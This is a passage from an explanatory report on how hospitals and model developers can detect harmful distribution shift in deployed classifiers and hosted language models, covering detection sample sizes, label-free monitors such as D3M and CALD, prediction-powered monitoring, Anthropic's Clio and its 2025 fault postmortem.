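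Pal and colleagues calculated a blind-spot mass of about 95% at τ = 5, both for data from wearable motion sensors and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code. These figures are less alarming than they look, partly because most diagnoses would be expected to appear fewer than five times in so few admissions. The result also depends on how finely the developer divides the cases. Dividing another set of sensor data into 78 states instead of 14 raised its blind-spot mass. Pal and colleagues also used each state's frequency in the sample as its probability, which gives no weight to states that never appeared.

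The method needs a list of states that affect the model's accuracy, which the developer is well placed to draw up, and a sample from the same distribution as the live cases. If all 10,000 X-rays came from two hospitals, the estimate would apply to those two and could be badly wrong for a third. A developer who wants a reliable estimate for a new customer therefore needs some of that customer's cases, or at least a count of how many belong to each state. The estimate can then show that portable X-rays are poorly covered, but someone still has to watch for a rise in their number after release.

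### One hospital or fifty

Once both parties have a suitable reference, the advantage depends on how widely the shift has spread. Suppose a tool normally flags 10% of scans, a rate established over a long period, and a fault at one hospital raises this to 13%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting the fault and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The number of scans it needs is approximately

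n = [1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ is the old rate, p₁ is the new one, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. With p₀ = 0.10 and p₁ = 0.13, n is about 840. A hospital that processes 50 scans a day will have enough in 17 days, while one that processes five a day will need 168.

Now suppose the developer receives telemetry from fifty hospitals, each with 50 scans a day, and monitors only the overall average. If one hospital shifts from 10% to 13%, the average moves from 10% to 10.06%. Detecting that change takes nearly two million scans, or about 786 days at 2,500 scans a day. If all fifty hospitals shift together, perhaps because of a faulty software update, the average also moves to 13%. The developer then needs the same 840 scans as a single hospital would, and it receives them in about a third of a day.

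The developer can avoid the problem of the average by testing each hospital separately. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, it can use the Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.1% for each hospital. It then needs about 1,790 scans from the faulty hospital, which takes 36 days. This is still about twice as long as the hospital would take by itself, but the comparison slightly favors the hospital because its own test uses the looser 5% limit. If all fifty hospitals test at that limit, there will be 2.5 false alarms on average, though each hospital's staff will see only their own.

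Using its average, the developer detects the fault as quickly as a single hospital's test does when about seven of the fifty hospitals share the fault. Detection takes the developer about 22 days with six affected hospitals and about 16 with seven.

The same arithmetic applies inside a hospital. Suppose five machines each produce ten scans a day and one of them develops the fault. The hospital's average rises to only 10.6%, and detecting this takes about 400 days. Testing all five machines separately, with a correction for five tests, takes about 124 days. If the staff know that an engineer upgraded one machine last Monday, they can test that machine alone, which takes only 84 days. Local knowledge therefore speeds up detection by reducing the number of tests needed, and it also helps to explain the cause.

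These figures assume that the old rate is known. If the hospital has to estimate it from its early use of the tool, it needs about 1,770 scans in the reference period and the same number afterwards. At five scans a day, each period would last almost a year. The hospital can shorten the wait by running the tool on stored scans from before the installation. It can also use a rate from similar hospitals, but it would then depend on the developer or a registry.

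The formula also applies only to a single test at the end of a planned period. A hospital that repeats the test every morning raises its chance of a false alarm above 5%, and should use a method designed for continuous checking, such as the cumulative-sum charts in FAMOS. The test also suits this fault particularly well because it examines the number that changed. If the cumulative distributions of the two sets of scores differed by at most three percentage points, a KS test would need more than 2,000 live scans just to reach its significance threshold, even with an enormous reference sample.

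Large faults are much easier to find. If the tool's rate doubles from 10% to 20%, a hospital needs only about 86 scans to detect the change, which takes less than two days at 50 scans a day and about 17 days at five. Local monitoring is therefore best for finding a substantial change at one hospital or on one machine, such as a new scanner, a local change in how staff order tests, or an upgrade like the one that tripled Mia's recall rate.

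Pooling data across sites is best for detecting small changes that affect many hospitals at once, such as a software update from the developer or a national change in diagnosis codes. It also helps small hospitals. If fifty hospitals with five scans a day all have the same fault, they can detect it together in under four days, whereas each would need 168 days alone. Pooling helps with rare findings too. Detecting a rise in a finding's rate from 1% to 1.3% takes about 9,400 scans, or 187 days at a hospital with 50 scans a day, but fifty such hospitals with the same problem collect that many in four days.

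The developer can combine the two views without receiving any scans. Rafael-Palou and colleagues propose measuring how widespread a shift is by the share of sites whose own monitors signal drift at the same time. Each hospital could test itself against its own reference and report only whether there was an alarm. With fifty hospitals and a 5% false-alarm rate, the developer should expect two or three false alarms in each round of tests. Ten or more would have a probability of less than one in a thousand, assuming false alarms were independent. If ten hospitals reported alarms, the developer could start looking for something they had in common.

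## Can anyone tell harmful shift from harmless shift without labels?

When ten hospitals report alarms at once, something has probably changed, but the classifier may be as accurate as before. If a monitor could show without labels that accuracy had fallen, a developer could detect harmful shift remotely and a hospital would not have to wait for outcomes.

### Identical X-rays, different diagnoses

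Some harmful shifts don't change a model's inputs or outputs. Suppose two hospitals have the same mix of patients and use the same pneumonia classifier, which flags 100 of every 1,000 X-rays. Of these 100 patients, 90 have pneumonia, as do 10 of the other 900, so the classifier is right 98% of the time. Then one hospital adopts a narrower definition of pneumonia, and 40 of the 90 no longer count as having it. The classifier there is now right 94% of the time, and half of its flags are false alarms. The X-rays, the scores and the number of flags are still the same as at the other hospital, where the classifier is still right 98% of the time.

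A monitor without labels calculates something from the inputs x and perhaps from the model's outputs f(x), which depend only on the inputs. If P(x) is the same at both hospitals, the result of any such calculation has the same distribution at both, so

Pr(alarm | new definition) = Pr(alarm | old definition)

A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate will therefore detect the new definition 5% of the time, which is no better than random alarms. Collecting more X-rays does not help, and neither does access to the model's internal values, which also depend only on the inputs. The developer therefore has no technical advantage here. Detecting the change requires reading the new guideline or checking the diagnoses.

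The problem remains when the inputs do change. Engineers can see that more X-rays come from portable machines, but the images do not come with the correct diagnoses needed to measure accuracy. Any method that estimates accuracy without labels has to rely on an assumption instead.

One common assumption is covariate shift, in which only the mix of images changes. If this holds and the reference sample contains enough labelled images like the new ones, the monitor can give those images more weight, much as in the earlier calculation for portable machines. Another assumption is label shift, in which only the disease rate changes. A third is that the model's confidence still predicts its accuracy as well as it did before.

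No one can confirm any of these assumptions from live inputs and outputs alone. Dolin and colleagues note that in practice the covariate-shift assumption usually cannot be verified without explicit testing.

### Accuracy estimates from confidence

Average thresholded confidence is a simple way to turn a model's confidence into an estimate of its accuracy. The developer takes a labelled reference sample and chooses a cutoff t so that

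share of reference cases with confidence above t = accuracy on the reference sample

The estimated accuracy on live cases is then the share with confidence above t. For example, if a classifier is right on 92% of reference X-rays and its confidence exceeds 0.71 on 92% of them, t is 0.71. If its confidence exceeds 0.71 on only 86% of the X-rays in a later month, the estimated accuracy for that month is 86%.

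This works well when the work is split between developer and hospital, because the developer needs labels only once, before release, and can send each hospital a single number. The hospital then needs only the scores from its own cases.

The estimate depends on how closely confidence tracks accuracy. Badea and colleagues write that such methods can fail when a shift changes the proxy, here confidence, without changing the errors, or changes the errors without changing the proxy. A new scanner might make the classifier slightly less confident about every image without changing any of its answers, and the estimate would wrongly fall. After the change of definition, confidence would stay the same, so the estimate would remain at 98%.

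Confidence can also be a weak guide to individual errors. Badea and colleagues trained models to predict the size of a classifier's error on each X-ray from the classifier's scores and several measures of its uncertainty. For the two classifiers they studied, these predictions explained only about 6% and 8% of the variation in error. An average over many cases can still be useful when individual predictions are this poor, but only if their mistakes cancel out, which a shift may prevent.

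### Models that disagree

Other monitors measure how often models disagree. Two models can do equally well on the developer's data while relying on different patterns, and they mostly give the same answers on familiar cases. If they often disagree about a hospital's cases, at least one of them must often be wrong, and the developer has no strong reason to think the deployed model is the more accurate one.

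Some disagreement monitors, such as Detectron, train additional models during use, which requires the original training data. D3M, the monitor described in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, avoids this by building the additional models into the original one. It works in three stages.

In D3M's training stage, the developer gives the network a final layer that produces a range of plausible scores for each possible answer, rather than the usual single score. The average over this range determines the model's answer. Random draws from the range act as slightly different versions of the model, most of which should fit the training data about equally well.

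In the calibration stage, the developer takes a batch of m cases that it kept out of training and draws K versions of the model. For each version k, it calculates how often that version disagrees with the model's usual answer, and it records the highest rate:

φ = max over k of (number of cases on which version k disagrees) / m

The developer needs no labels at this stage. They repeat the procedure with many batches to get a list of the maximum disagreement rates to expect when nothing has shifted.

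During deployment, the hospital collects m live cases and calculates φ in the same way. D3M raises an alarm if the result is among the highest values on the list, for example in the top 10%. Suppose that with batches of 50, the maximum exceeds nine disagreements in only a tenth of the calibration rounds. A live batch with 15 would then set off the alarm. The hospital needs only the model and the list, and the calculation is light enough to run on a small device.

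The team tested D3M on three datasets where the shift was known to reduce accuracy: heart-disease records from different hospitals, photographs collected by a slightly different procedure, and lymph-node slides from different hospitals. The table shows the percentage of harmful shifts that each of four monitors detected from batches of 10 and 50 cases, with a false-alarm limit of 10%.

| Monitor | Heart records, 10 / 50 | Photographs, 10 / 50 | Slides, 10 / 50 |
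|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 / 69 | 40 / 74 | 89 / 99 |
| Detectron | 24 / 82 | 37 / 83 | 97 / 96 |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 15 / 98 | 3 / 4 | 11 / 59 |
| Black box shift detection | 13 / 46 | 7 / 12 | 16 / 87 |

D3M did roughly as well as Detectron, but its results varied widely between training runs. With batches of 20 heart records, it detected 25% of the shifts on average, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points over ten runs. A developer normally releases the monitor from a single run, which could easily be one that hardly works.

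Avoiding alarms when a shift is harmless is a harder test for D3M. The team trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict which patients would die within 14 days, then tested it on records from each later half-year. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other monitors. When the team trained a model on adults aged 18 to 52 and tested it on growing proportions of other age groups, performance fell clearly and all the monitors detected the change. These results are encouraging, but the evidence on naturally occurring harmless shift comes from one set of records.

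The mathematical guarantees hold only if the correct answer for each input has not changed, so they don't cover the new definition of pneumonia. Under these guarantees, a harmful shift is one that increases disagreement among models that fit the original data well. A shift that makes the model less accurate must increase disagreement, because the correct rule is itself one of the possible models. But disagreement can also rise when the original model is right and the others are wrong.

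An alarm from D3M is a good reason to collect labels, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen. The paper gives a condition under which rising disagreement would prove a loss of accuracy, but no real shift can meet it. Disagreement between two models would have to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs, which is the largest change in the probability of any set of inputs. The inputs on which the models disagree are one such set, so disagreement cannot rise by more than the distance itself.

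D3M reduces the operator's dependence on training data only if the developer has prepared for it. The developer has to train the special final layer along with the rest of the network, choose several settings carefully and run the calibration. A hospital can't add D3M to a finished product, though it can ask for something similar before it buys one.

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, a newer monitor for prior-fitted networks (PFNs). These networks make predictions from tables of data after receiving labelled examples as part of the input, with no further training. CALD requires briefly retraining the last part of the network to contradict the network's own answers on live cases while staying correct on a few labelled older cases. These two aims conflict when the live cases are familiar. If the retraining achieves both easily, the live cases are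 probably unfamiliar, and CALD raises an alarm.

On 14 datasets, CALD matched or beat 15 other methods at detecting harmful shifts and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones. But the theorem behind it covers only severe shifts, and the theorem's condition failed on all ten datasets the team checked. CALD also needs labelled cases and the ability to alter the network during use. An operator that downloads a PFN and supplies its own examples has both, but a customer of a hosted model usually cannot alter the network.

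### Alarms about changes that do no harm

Researchers usually judge a monitor by how many shifts it detects, so alarms about harmless shifts count in its favor. Badea and colleagues constructed six shifts that could not affect a classifier's answers. On these shifts, described earlier, the monitor of internal values always raised an alarm and the monitor of outputs never did.

The construction relies on the classifier's final layer, which converts a list h of 1,024 internal values into scores z:

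z = Wh + b

Here W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. If a change δ satisfies Wδ = 0, adding it to h leaves every score as it was. Because there are far more internal values than scores, a great many such changes exist. The researchers started with the direction v in which the internal values of the reference images varied most and removed the part that affects the scores:

v_null = v − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁺Wv

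The symbol ⁺ stands for a generalised inverse, which exists even when an ordinary inverse does not. They then added multiples of v_null to the internal values for every image. The largest change in any of the 18 scores was about 0.00000000000004, which is rounding error.

This calculation requires W itself. Someone who has only internal values and scores could try to estimate W, but the estimate is numerically unstable, and any error in it would let part of the change affect the scores. A hospital with a finished product usually has neither W nor h. Badea and colleagues could do the work because both classifiers' weights were public. For a commercial product, the developer would have to run the test before release and report how much internal change has no effect on the model's scores.

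The altered X-rays in the same study suggest that such irrelevant change is common. For a typical alteration, about 87% of the squared change in the internal values was in directions that had no effect on the five scores examined. The internal monitor's higher alarm rate on these X-rays is therefore not evidence that it is better at finding harm.

The researchers also tested how well each monitor predicted the size of the harm, which they measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For each monitor, they fitted the relation between its signal and the harm on one classifier, using nine kinds of image alteration, then predicted the harm from a tenth kind on the other classifier. The monitor that used the average change in predicted probabilities did best, with a mean error of 0.0068. Always guessing the average harm from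 the other nine kinds gave an error of 0.0148, and the internal monitor did no better.

When the researchers measured harm by the loss of AUC, the ranking of the monitors reversed. The average change in probabilities did 63% worse than guessing, while one version of the internal monitor did 43% better. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a shift that raises everyone's probability equally can worsen the Brier score without changing the AUC. A hospital and a developer therefore need to agree on a measure of harm before they choose a monitor.

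Both classifiers were fairly weak, with average AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, below the 0.75 minimum the researchers had set in advance. The alterations were also artificial. In two stronger models, internal change again did not track harm. The internal monitor also missed all six shifts designed to move the scores, while the output monitor detected the four larger ones.

Learning how a signal relates to harm required labelled images. A developer can learn this relation from its test data before release, but the relation may not hold for kinds of shift the developer did not test. Badea and colleagues recommend that staff check the scanner settings and the source of the data when an internal monitor raises an alarm but the outputs have not changed. Withdrawing the model would require further evidence, such as labels.

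### What a few labels add

Even a small random sample of labelled live cases removes the basic limit, because the labels reflect the current definition of the disease. The question is how small the sample can be. Suppose a hospital knows that its classifier used to be 90% accurate and wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. The formula used earlier for flagged scans, with a 5% false-alarm rate, gives

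n = [1.96·√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84·√(0.85 × 0.15)]² / 0.05² ≈ 316

A radiologist who spends three minutes on each X-ray needs about 16 hours to review about 320 of them. A test that looks only for a fall in accuracy needs about 250 cases. If the hospital has to estimate the old accuracy as well, it needs about 686 cases from each period. Detecting a fall from 90% to 88% takes about 1,850 cases even when the old accuracy is known.

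Rare diseases require more labels. To tell whether the classifier still finds 90% of pneumonia cases or only 85%, the hospital needs 316 patients with pneumonia. If one patient in twenty has the disease, the hospital would have to label about 6,300 randomly chosen X-rays to find that many.

*Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, a scoping review, raises the question of how many patients a hospital must misclassify before it can detect a drop in performance. If it takes 316 labelled cases to detect a drop from 90% to 85% accuracy, those cases would contain about 47 errors, 16 more than at 90%. But if the hospital labels only one case in ten, it will have processed 3,160 patients by then, and the drop will have caused about 158 extra errors.

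Labels are also needed to confirm that a repair worked. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) calculates how many cases are needed to compare an old and a new model on the same cases. With 600 labelled cases, the smallest difference in accuracy that the comparison can reliably detect is 1.7 to 3.4 percentage points, depending on how often only one of the models is right. That calculation accepts a 16% chance of wrongly preferring the new model. Detecting a one-point difference takes thousands of labelled cases.

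One way to reduce these numbers is to combine a few real labels with many substitute labels from another AI system. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, do this in a way that remains valid even if the substitute labels are bad. In the simplest version,

estimated error = A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate on unlabelled cases according to the substitute labels, B is the real error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on the labelled cases according to the substitute labels. Suppose a second AI system reads 1,500 X-rays and disagrees with the classifier on 8% of them. A radiologist reads another 100 and finds that the classifier was wrong on 12%, while the second system disagreed with it on only 9%. The estimate is 8% + (12% − 9%) = 11%. A poor second system makes the estimate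 noisier but does not push it systematically up or down.

The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than an agreed tolerance. It can check after every case while keeping its overall false-alarm rate within the chosen limit. This guarantee holds however the data shift, as long as the labelled cases are a random sample of the live ones.

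In the experiments, one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases arrived at each step. In a test with gradually noisier photographs, the true average error passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the real labels did so at about step 800. A monitor with no labels never raised one during the experiment. In a test with a language model answering questions, the error passed the limit at step 280, the combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, and the monitor using only real labels did so at about step 530. The substitute labels therefore saved only 30 or 40 real labels out of several hundred, even with a generous false-alarm limit of 25%. A better second system leads to an earlier alarm. When the strongest of five language models supplied the substitute labels, the alarm came at about step 450, compared with step 509 for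 the model with the latest alarm.

The monitor averages the error over the whole time since deployment, so it reacts slowly after a long period of good performance. If the error is 10% for a year and then jumps to 20%, the average takes another year to reach 15%. A hospital would do better to restart the average regularly, or after any known change.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of real labels needed falls by about R² × 100%, where R² is the share of variation that the substitute labels explain. If the second system explained half of the variation in the classifier's errors, the hospital would need about 158 labels instead of 316. Badea and colleagues' error predictors explained 6% and 8% of the variation, so they would reduce the number needed by only about 20.

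### Who can get the labels

The operator is usually the only party that learns what happened to each case, but it may learn late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from business. A bank may confirm a fraud only after an investigation or a customer's complaint, and it learns of a loan default months after lending the money. It never learns some outcomes, such as whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid.

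Operators can use signals that arrive earlier or are easier to collect than labels. Dolin and colleagues mention billing codes and laboratory results, as well as 30-day readmission as a substitute for 90-day readmission. These signals can drift too. If a hospital changes its billing rules, the model may seem less accurate even though only the paperwork has changed.

A developer that receives images can pay its own radiologists to label them. This gives it expert judgements but not outcomes, and the radiologists may not follow the hospital's current definitions. In the example of the two hospitals, radiologists using the old definition would find the classifier still right 98% of the time, so the developer would miss the shift.

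The operator's experts also need a reliable standard to judge against. The scoping review on monitoring clinical AI warns that the accepted "ground truth" is sometimes far from a gold standard, and that monitoring patient outcomes can then be more useful than checking the model against doubtful labels. Only the hospital can track these outcomes, but they depend on the treatment as well as on the model.

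### Outcomes that treatment changes

A successful alert can make the model look wrong. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. A model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those 80. It finds 75% of the cases, and 60% of its alerts are correct. Doctors treat the flagged patients early and prevent sepsis in 30 of them. The hospital's records will show 50 cases of sepsis, 30 among the flagged patients and 20 among the others. Based on these records, the model appears to have found only 60% of the cases, and only 30% of its alerts appear correct.

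The apparent accuracy will also change whenever the staff's behaviour does. The model will seem to get worse if doctors start to respond faster, and then seem to recover if they start to ignore the alerts. A developer that receives only scores and outcomes could easily mistake either change for a shift in the patients.

The distortion can go the other way when an alert leads to more tests. Doctors may find disease in flagged patients that they would have missed in others, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

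Statisticians can partly correct for this if they know which patients received treatment and why. The operator has most of that information, but a doctor may have acted on something she noticed at the bedside and never recorded. A hospital could avoid the problem by hiding the alerts for a random group of patients, but few hospitals would accept that once they believed the alerts prevented harm. A hospital could instead ask experts to judge each alert from what was known when it fired, but that takes more of the experts' time. Treatment would have made outcomes alone hard to interpret at Michigan in 2020, when nurses complained of too many sepsis alerts.

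### A broken pipeline or a changed population

An operator waiting for labels can still use old ones to estimate the effect of a shift, if it knows what changed. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music-streaming service whose model predicts which subscribers will cancel. One week, the model receives lower figures for listening activity. Subscribers may be listening less, in which case more of them are likely to cancel. Or a failed join may have left some accounts unmatched to their listening records and filled in zeros for people who listen as much as ever.

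The right estimate of accuracy depends on which explanation is true. If the population has changed, the service can give more weight to inactive subscribers in its old labelled data. If the recording has changed, it should keep the same subscribers and alter their recorded activity. Leest and colleagues simulated both causes and measured each approach's error in estimating the model's F1 score. This score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cancellations found.

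| What really happened | Error if we assume no change | Error if we assume the population changed | Error if we assume the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| A join failed | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Making the wrong assumption was worse than ignoring the shift altogether. When both causes were present, neither single explanation worked.

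Their solution, counterfactual model testing, reproduces each known change on old cases with known labels. If the service's logs show that the join failed for 30% of accounts, the tester blanks out the same data for a random 30% of the old cases. The tester then reweights the old cases to match the current population, using only data that the fault did not affect. Finally, the tester runs the model on these cases and compares its predictions with the known labels. To estimate how much repairing a fault would help, the tester repeats the calculation without that fault.

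For the subscription data with missing values, the method reduced the average error in the estimated F1 score to 0.068, compared with 0.112 for assuming no change and 0.099 for ordinary reweighting. For a loan-default model with missing values, however, assuming no change gave slightly better F1 estimates. The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so they knew exactly what had gone wrong. When they introduced four faults at once and hid some of them from the method, its estimates became less accurate.

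The necessary information comes from the operator's systems, including whether each join succeeded, how old the data were when the model used them, and which version of the software prepared them. A developer that receives only the finished inputs sees activity fall but cannot tell why. The operator could add these records to its telemetry or run the tests itself, which requires only the ability to send cases to the model.

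Leest and colleagues also followed a subscription model over twelve simulated weeks, with labels arriving after 37 days. In the sixth week, a failed join affected many subscribers, but repairing it would have gained little. Correcting a table of payment methods would have gained more, so an operator that responded to the largest visible change would have made the less useful repair.

In the eighth week, the model's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. The faults the researchers had introduced did not cause the drop. The share of subscribers who cancelled had almost doubled since the week before, for reasons the researchers could not establish. A real operator would have had to wait for the labels to find this out.

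## Does running the model let the developer see the shift?

The streaming service could search its own logs because it ran the model itself. A developer that sells a model to other organisations usually can't do that unless it also hosts the model. Suppose a hospital uses a hosted language model to turn doctors' notes into letters for patients. Every note goes to computers owned by the developer or a cloud company. The developer then seems to have a steady supply of live cases to compare with its reference sample, which the maker of the pneumonia classifier lacked. The contract and the developer's own privacy rules determine how many of those cases it can use.

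### What reaches the developer

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has described its own limits in some detail. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that automatically summarises how people use Claude, and lists the customers whose conversations the study left out. The table lists those exclusions alongside what reaches the developer under each arrangement. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests to the model.

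| How the customer gets the model | What reaches the developer's computers | In Anthropic's 2024 study? |
|---|---|---|
| Free or individual paid chat account | Whole conversations | Yes |
| Business chat account | Whole conversations | No |
| The developer's own API | Every request and answer | No |
| API with a contract against data retention | Every request and answer, with nothing kept afterwards | No |
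| Another company's cloud | Whatever the two companies have agreed | No |
| Downloaded open weights | Nothing | No |

The study therefore left out the customers most like a hospital or a bank. Anthropic's safety investigations also covered some traffic from its own API, and a small number of authorised staff could trace the results to individual accounts. They still left out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements. These were one company's rules in 2024, so a hospital that expects its developer to look for shift should check what its own contract allows.

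Detection is still technically possible under a ban on retention. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test needs only a histogram, so the developer could add each note's length to the histogram and then discard the note. If the contract permits this, an engineer could see that notes had doubled in length since Monday. But the developer would no longer have the notes, so only the hospital could find out why they had grown longer.

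A developer that sells its model through another company's cloud may still get operating figures. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which describes faults that degraded Claude in August and September 2025, reports that one fault misrouted up to 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. A company can count misrouted requests without reading them, so these figures do not show that Anthropic could see what Bedrock's customers were asking. If operators download the weights, the developer gets such figures only when operators send them, and Rao and colleagues found little such sharing.

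Even a whole conversation covers only part of a case. The hospital's software selects which notes to send, and a doctor may correct the letter before it goes out. The developer may notice that the patients are younger if the hospital starts sending notes from its children's ward, but it won't notice that doctors have started rewriting half of the letters unless the hospital sends back the corrections.

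### Clio's summaries of conversations

People send Claude millions of messages a day, far more than any team could read. Tamkin and colleagues also wanted to protect users' privacy and spare reviewers from distressing material. Their system, Clio, therefore uses language models to do most of the reading.

For each conversation, Clio records a few attributes, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. It converts the topic description into an embedding and groups similar embeddings with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest of k centres. A model then reads a sample from each group and writes a title and short summary for the group. Clio arranges the thousands of groups into a hierarchy and displays them on a map, which analysts can colour by size, growth rate or another attribute.

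The growth rates are what make Clio useful for detecting shift. If p(c) is the share of conversations in group c, an analyst could measure the change between two months as

T = ½ · sum over c of |p_new(c) − p_old(c)|

If tax questions rise from 2% to 7% of conversations and every other topic shrinks slightly, T is five percentage points. The analyst has to sort the conversations from both months into the same groups, because running k-means afresh each month would produce different groups, and part of the apparent change would come from the sorting.

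To check Clio's accuracy, the team generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing, which implies about 20 categories. If the 6% of errors were spread evenly, each category would wrongly receive about 0.3% of all conversations. A topic that made up 0.1% of use would then appear to make up 0.4%. Constant errors like these mostly cancel when an analyst compares two months. But Tamkin and colleagues warn that the model may misread slang or miss recent news, so a shift in how people write could also make Clio less accurate.

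Clio is cheap enough to run often. Anthropic estimates that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Anthropic ran Clio when it expected change, such as after the October 2024 launch of a Claude model that could operate a computer and in the months before that year's US elections. The monitoring team knows where to look when it knows the date of a change, as it does with a scanner upgrade.

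The privacy protections make Clio much less useful for finding a shift at one hospital. The models have instructions to leave out private details, and Clio deletes any group with too few conversations or accounts. Another model then removes summaries that still contain private information, which the team defines to include anything that could identify a small organisation, such as a business with 15 staff. If one small clinic's notes change, Clio will either hide the change in a larger group or delete it. The safety investigations did not use the size limits or the final check, so they could find such a change, but their purpose was to catch people who broke Anthropic's rules.

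In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no private information remained in the final summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size and describes a final check that scores each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. If such attacks work in practice, businesses will have a good reason to keep refusing even automated summaries.

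Clio also misses most of what makes a shift harmful. It can show that many notes now follow a new template, but not whether the letters are for patients or for training new staff, because the text does not always make the user's purpose clear. It covers only conversations, so it can't show whether a patient misunderstood a letter and took the wrong dose. It also can't establish that the letter was right, because judging harm requires labels or an assumption in their place. Tamkin and colleagues add that Clio is no use for finding rare events and cannot prove that something never happened.

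Clio came closest to measuring performance by comparing two AI systems. Anthropic uses classifiers to flag conversations that may break its rules. The team had a Claude model score the same conversations for how concerning they were, and treated its scores as correct. Across groups of conversations, the average score and the share flagged had a correlation of 0.71. Where the two systems disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A developer can use disagreements like these to find weak spots in live use without human labels, but it will miss every error the two systems share.

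### When the model changes and the cases don't

A hosted model can change while the hospital's notes stay the same. In the earlier formula for expected error, f changes and P(x, y) stays fixed. This isn't distribution shift, but the hospital sees the same symptom when the letters suddenly look different. The hospital has to guess the cause, because the developer has the records that could explain the change.

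A hospital can tell the two apart with a fixed set of prompts. It could write 25 invented notes, send each one to the model several times in March, and keep the answers. In June it would send the same notes with the same settings. A difference could not come from new patients or a new template, because the notes are identical. If the answers to the invented notes have stayed the same but letters to real patients have changed, the cause is probably in the hospital.

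The repetition is necessary because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so two answers to the same note can differ even when nothing has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats the problem as a two-sample test on the answers. The paper compares several tests and comes with a public collection of one million answers from five models. The collection includes answers from versions that use less precise numbers to save computing power, versions with a hidden watermark, and versions hosted by different companies.

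Maximum mean discrepancy, the measure of similarity within and between samples, works for text too. In the simplest case, the model answers a prompt with yes or no, and two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Suppose the model said yes 90% of the time in March and 70% in June. The average similarity is 0.82 within March, 0.58 within June and 0.66 between the two, so

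MMD² = 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08

The hospital would need about 62 answers from each month for an 80% chance of detecting this change, by the usual formula for comparing two proportions. For longer answers, it could score similarity by how much of the text matches and average the scores over many prompts.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) more recently applied the test to "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. It compared eight model configurations from three such services with the official versions, using competition mathematics, science questions and two sets of harmful requests. For GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 from one service, the answers to both the mathematics and the science questions differed significantly from the official ones. A separate method that tries to identify a model from its answers broadly supported these results. A hospital that buys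 from such a reseller may be monitoring a different model from the one it paid for.

The paper warns that passing the test does not prove a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts and answers in the sample. A model can also fail because an update improved its letters. The hospital also needs something to compare with. Customers of a reseller can use the official service, but once a developer replaces its own model, the old version may no longer be available. A hospital that hasn't saved its March answers may then be unable to run the test in June.

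### Claude's faults in 2025

Running the servers did not let Anthropic detect its own faults quickly. On 5 August 2025, a routing error began sending about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread work between servers increased the misrouting, which peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests during one hour on 31 August.

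Two more faults began in late August. A misconfiguration made some servers occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code. A change in how Claude picks each word, or piece of a word, exposed a bug in a compiler, the software that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes excluded the most probable choice.

Users began complaining in early August. Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and it began investigating only late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its usual safeguards include benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and trial releases to small groups. According to Anthropic, its evaluations did not detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

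Sample size may also have been a problem. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them produce wrong answers, a model's accuracy falls from 90% to about 89.3%. Detecting that fall would take about 13,900 questions, by the formula used earlier for labelled cases. A benchmark also has to follow the same route as customers' requests, or it will miss a routing fault. Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

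The complaints came from people who had used the live system, but they were hard to interpret because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and some users had trouble while others saw normal performance. The routing also tended to send a user's later requests to the same server as the first, so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have it happen again. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the servers.

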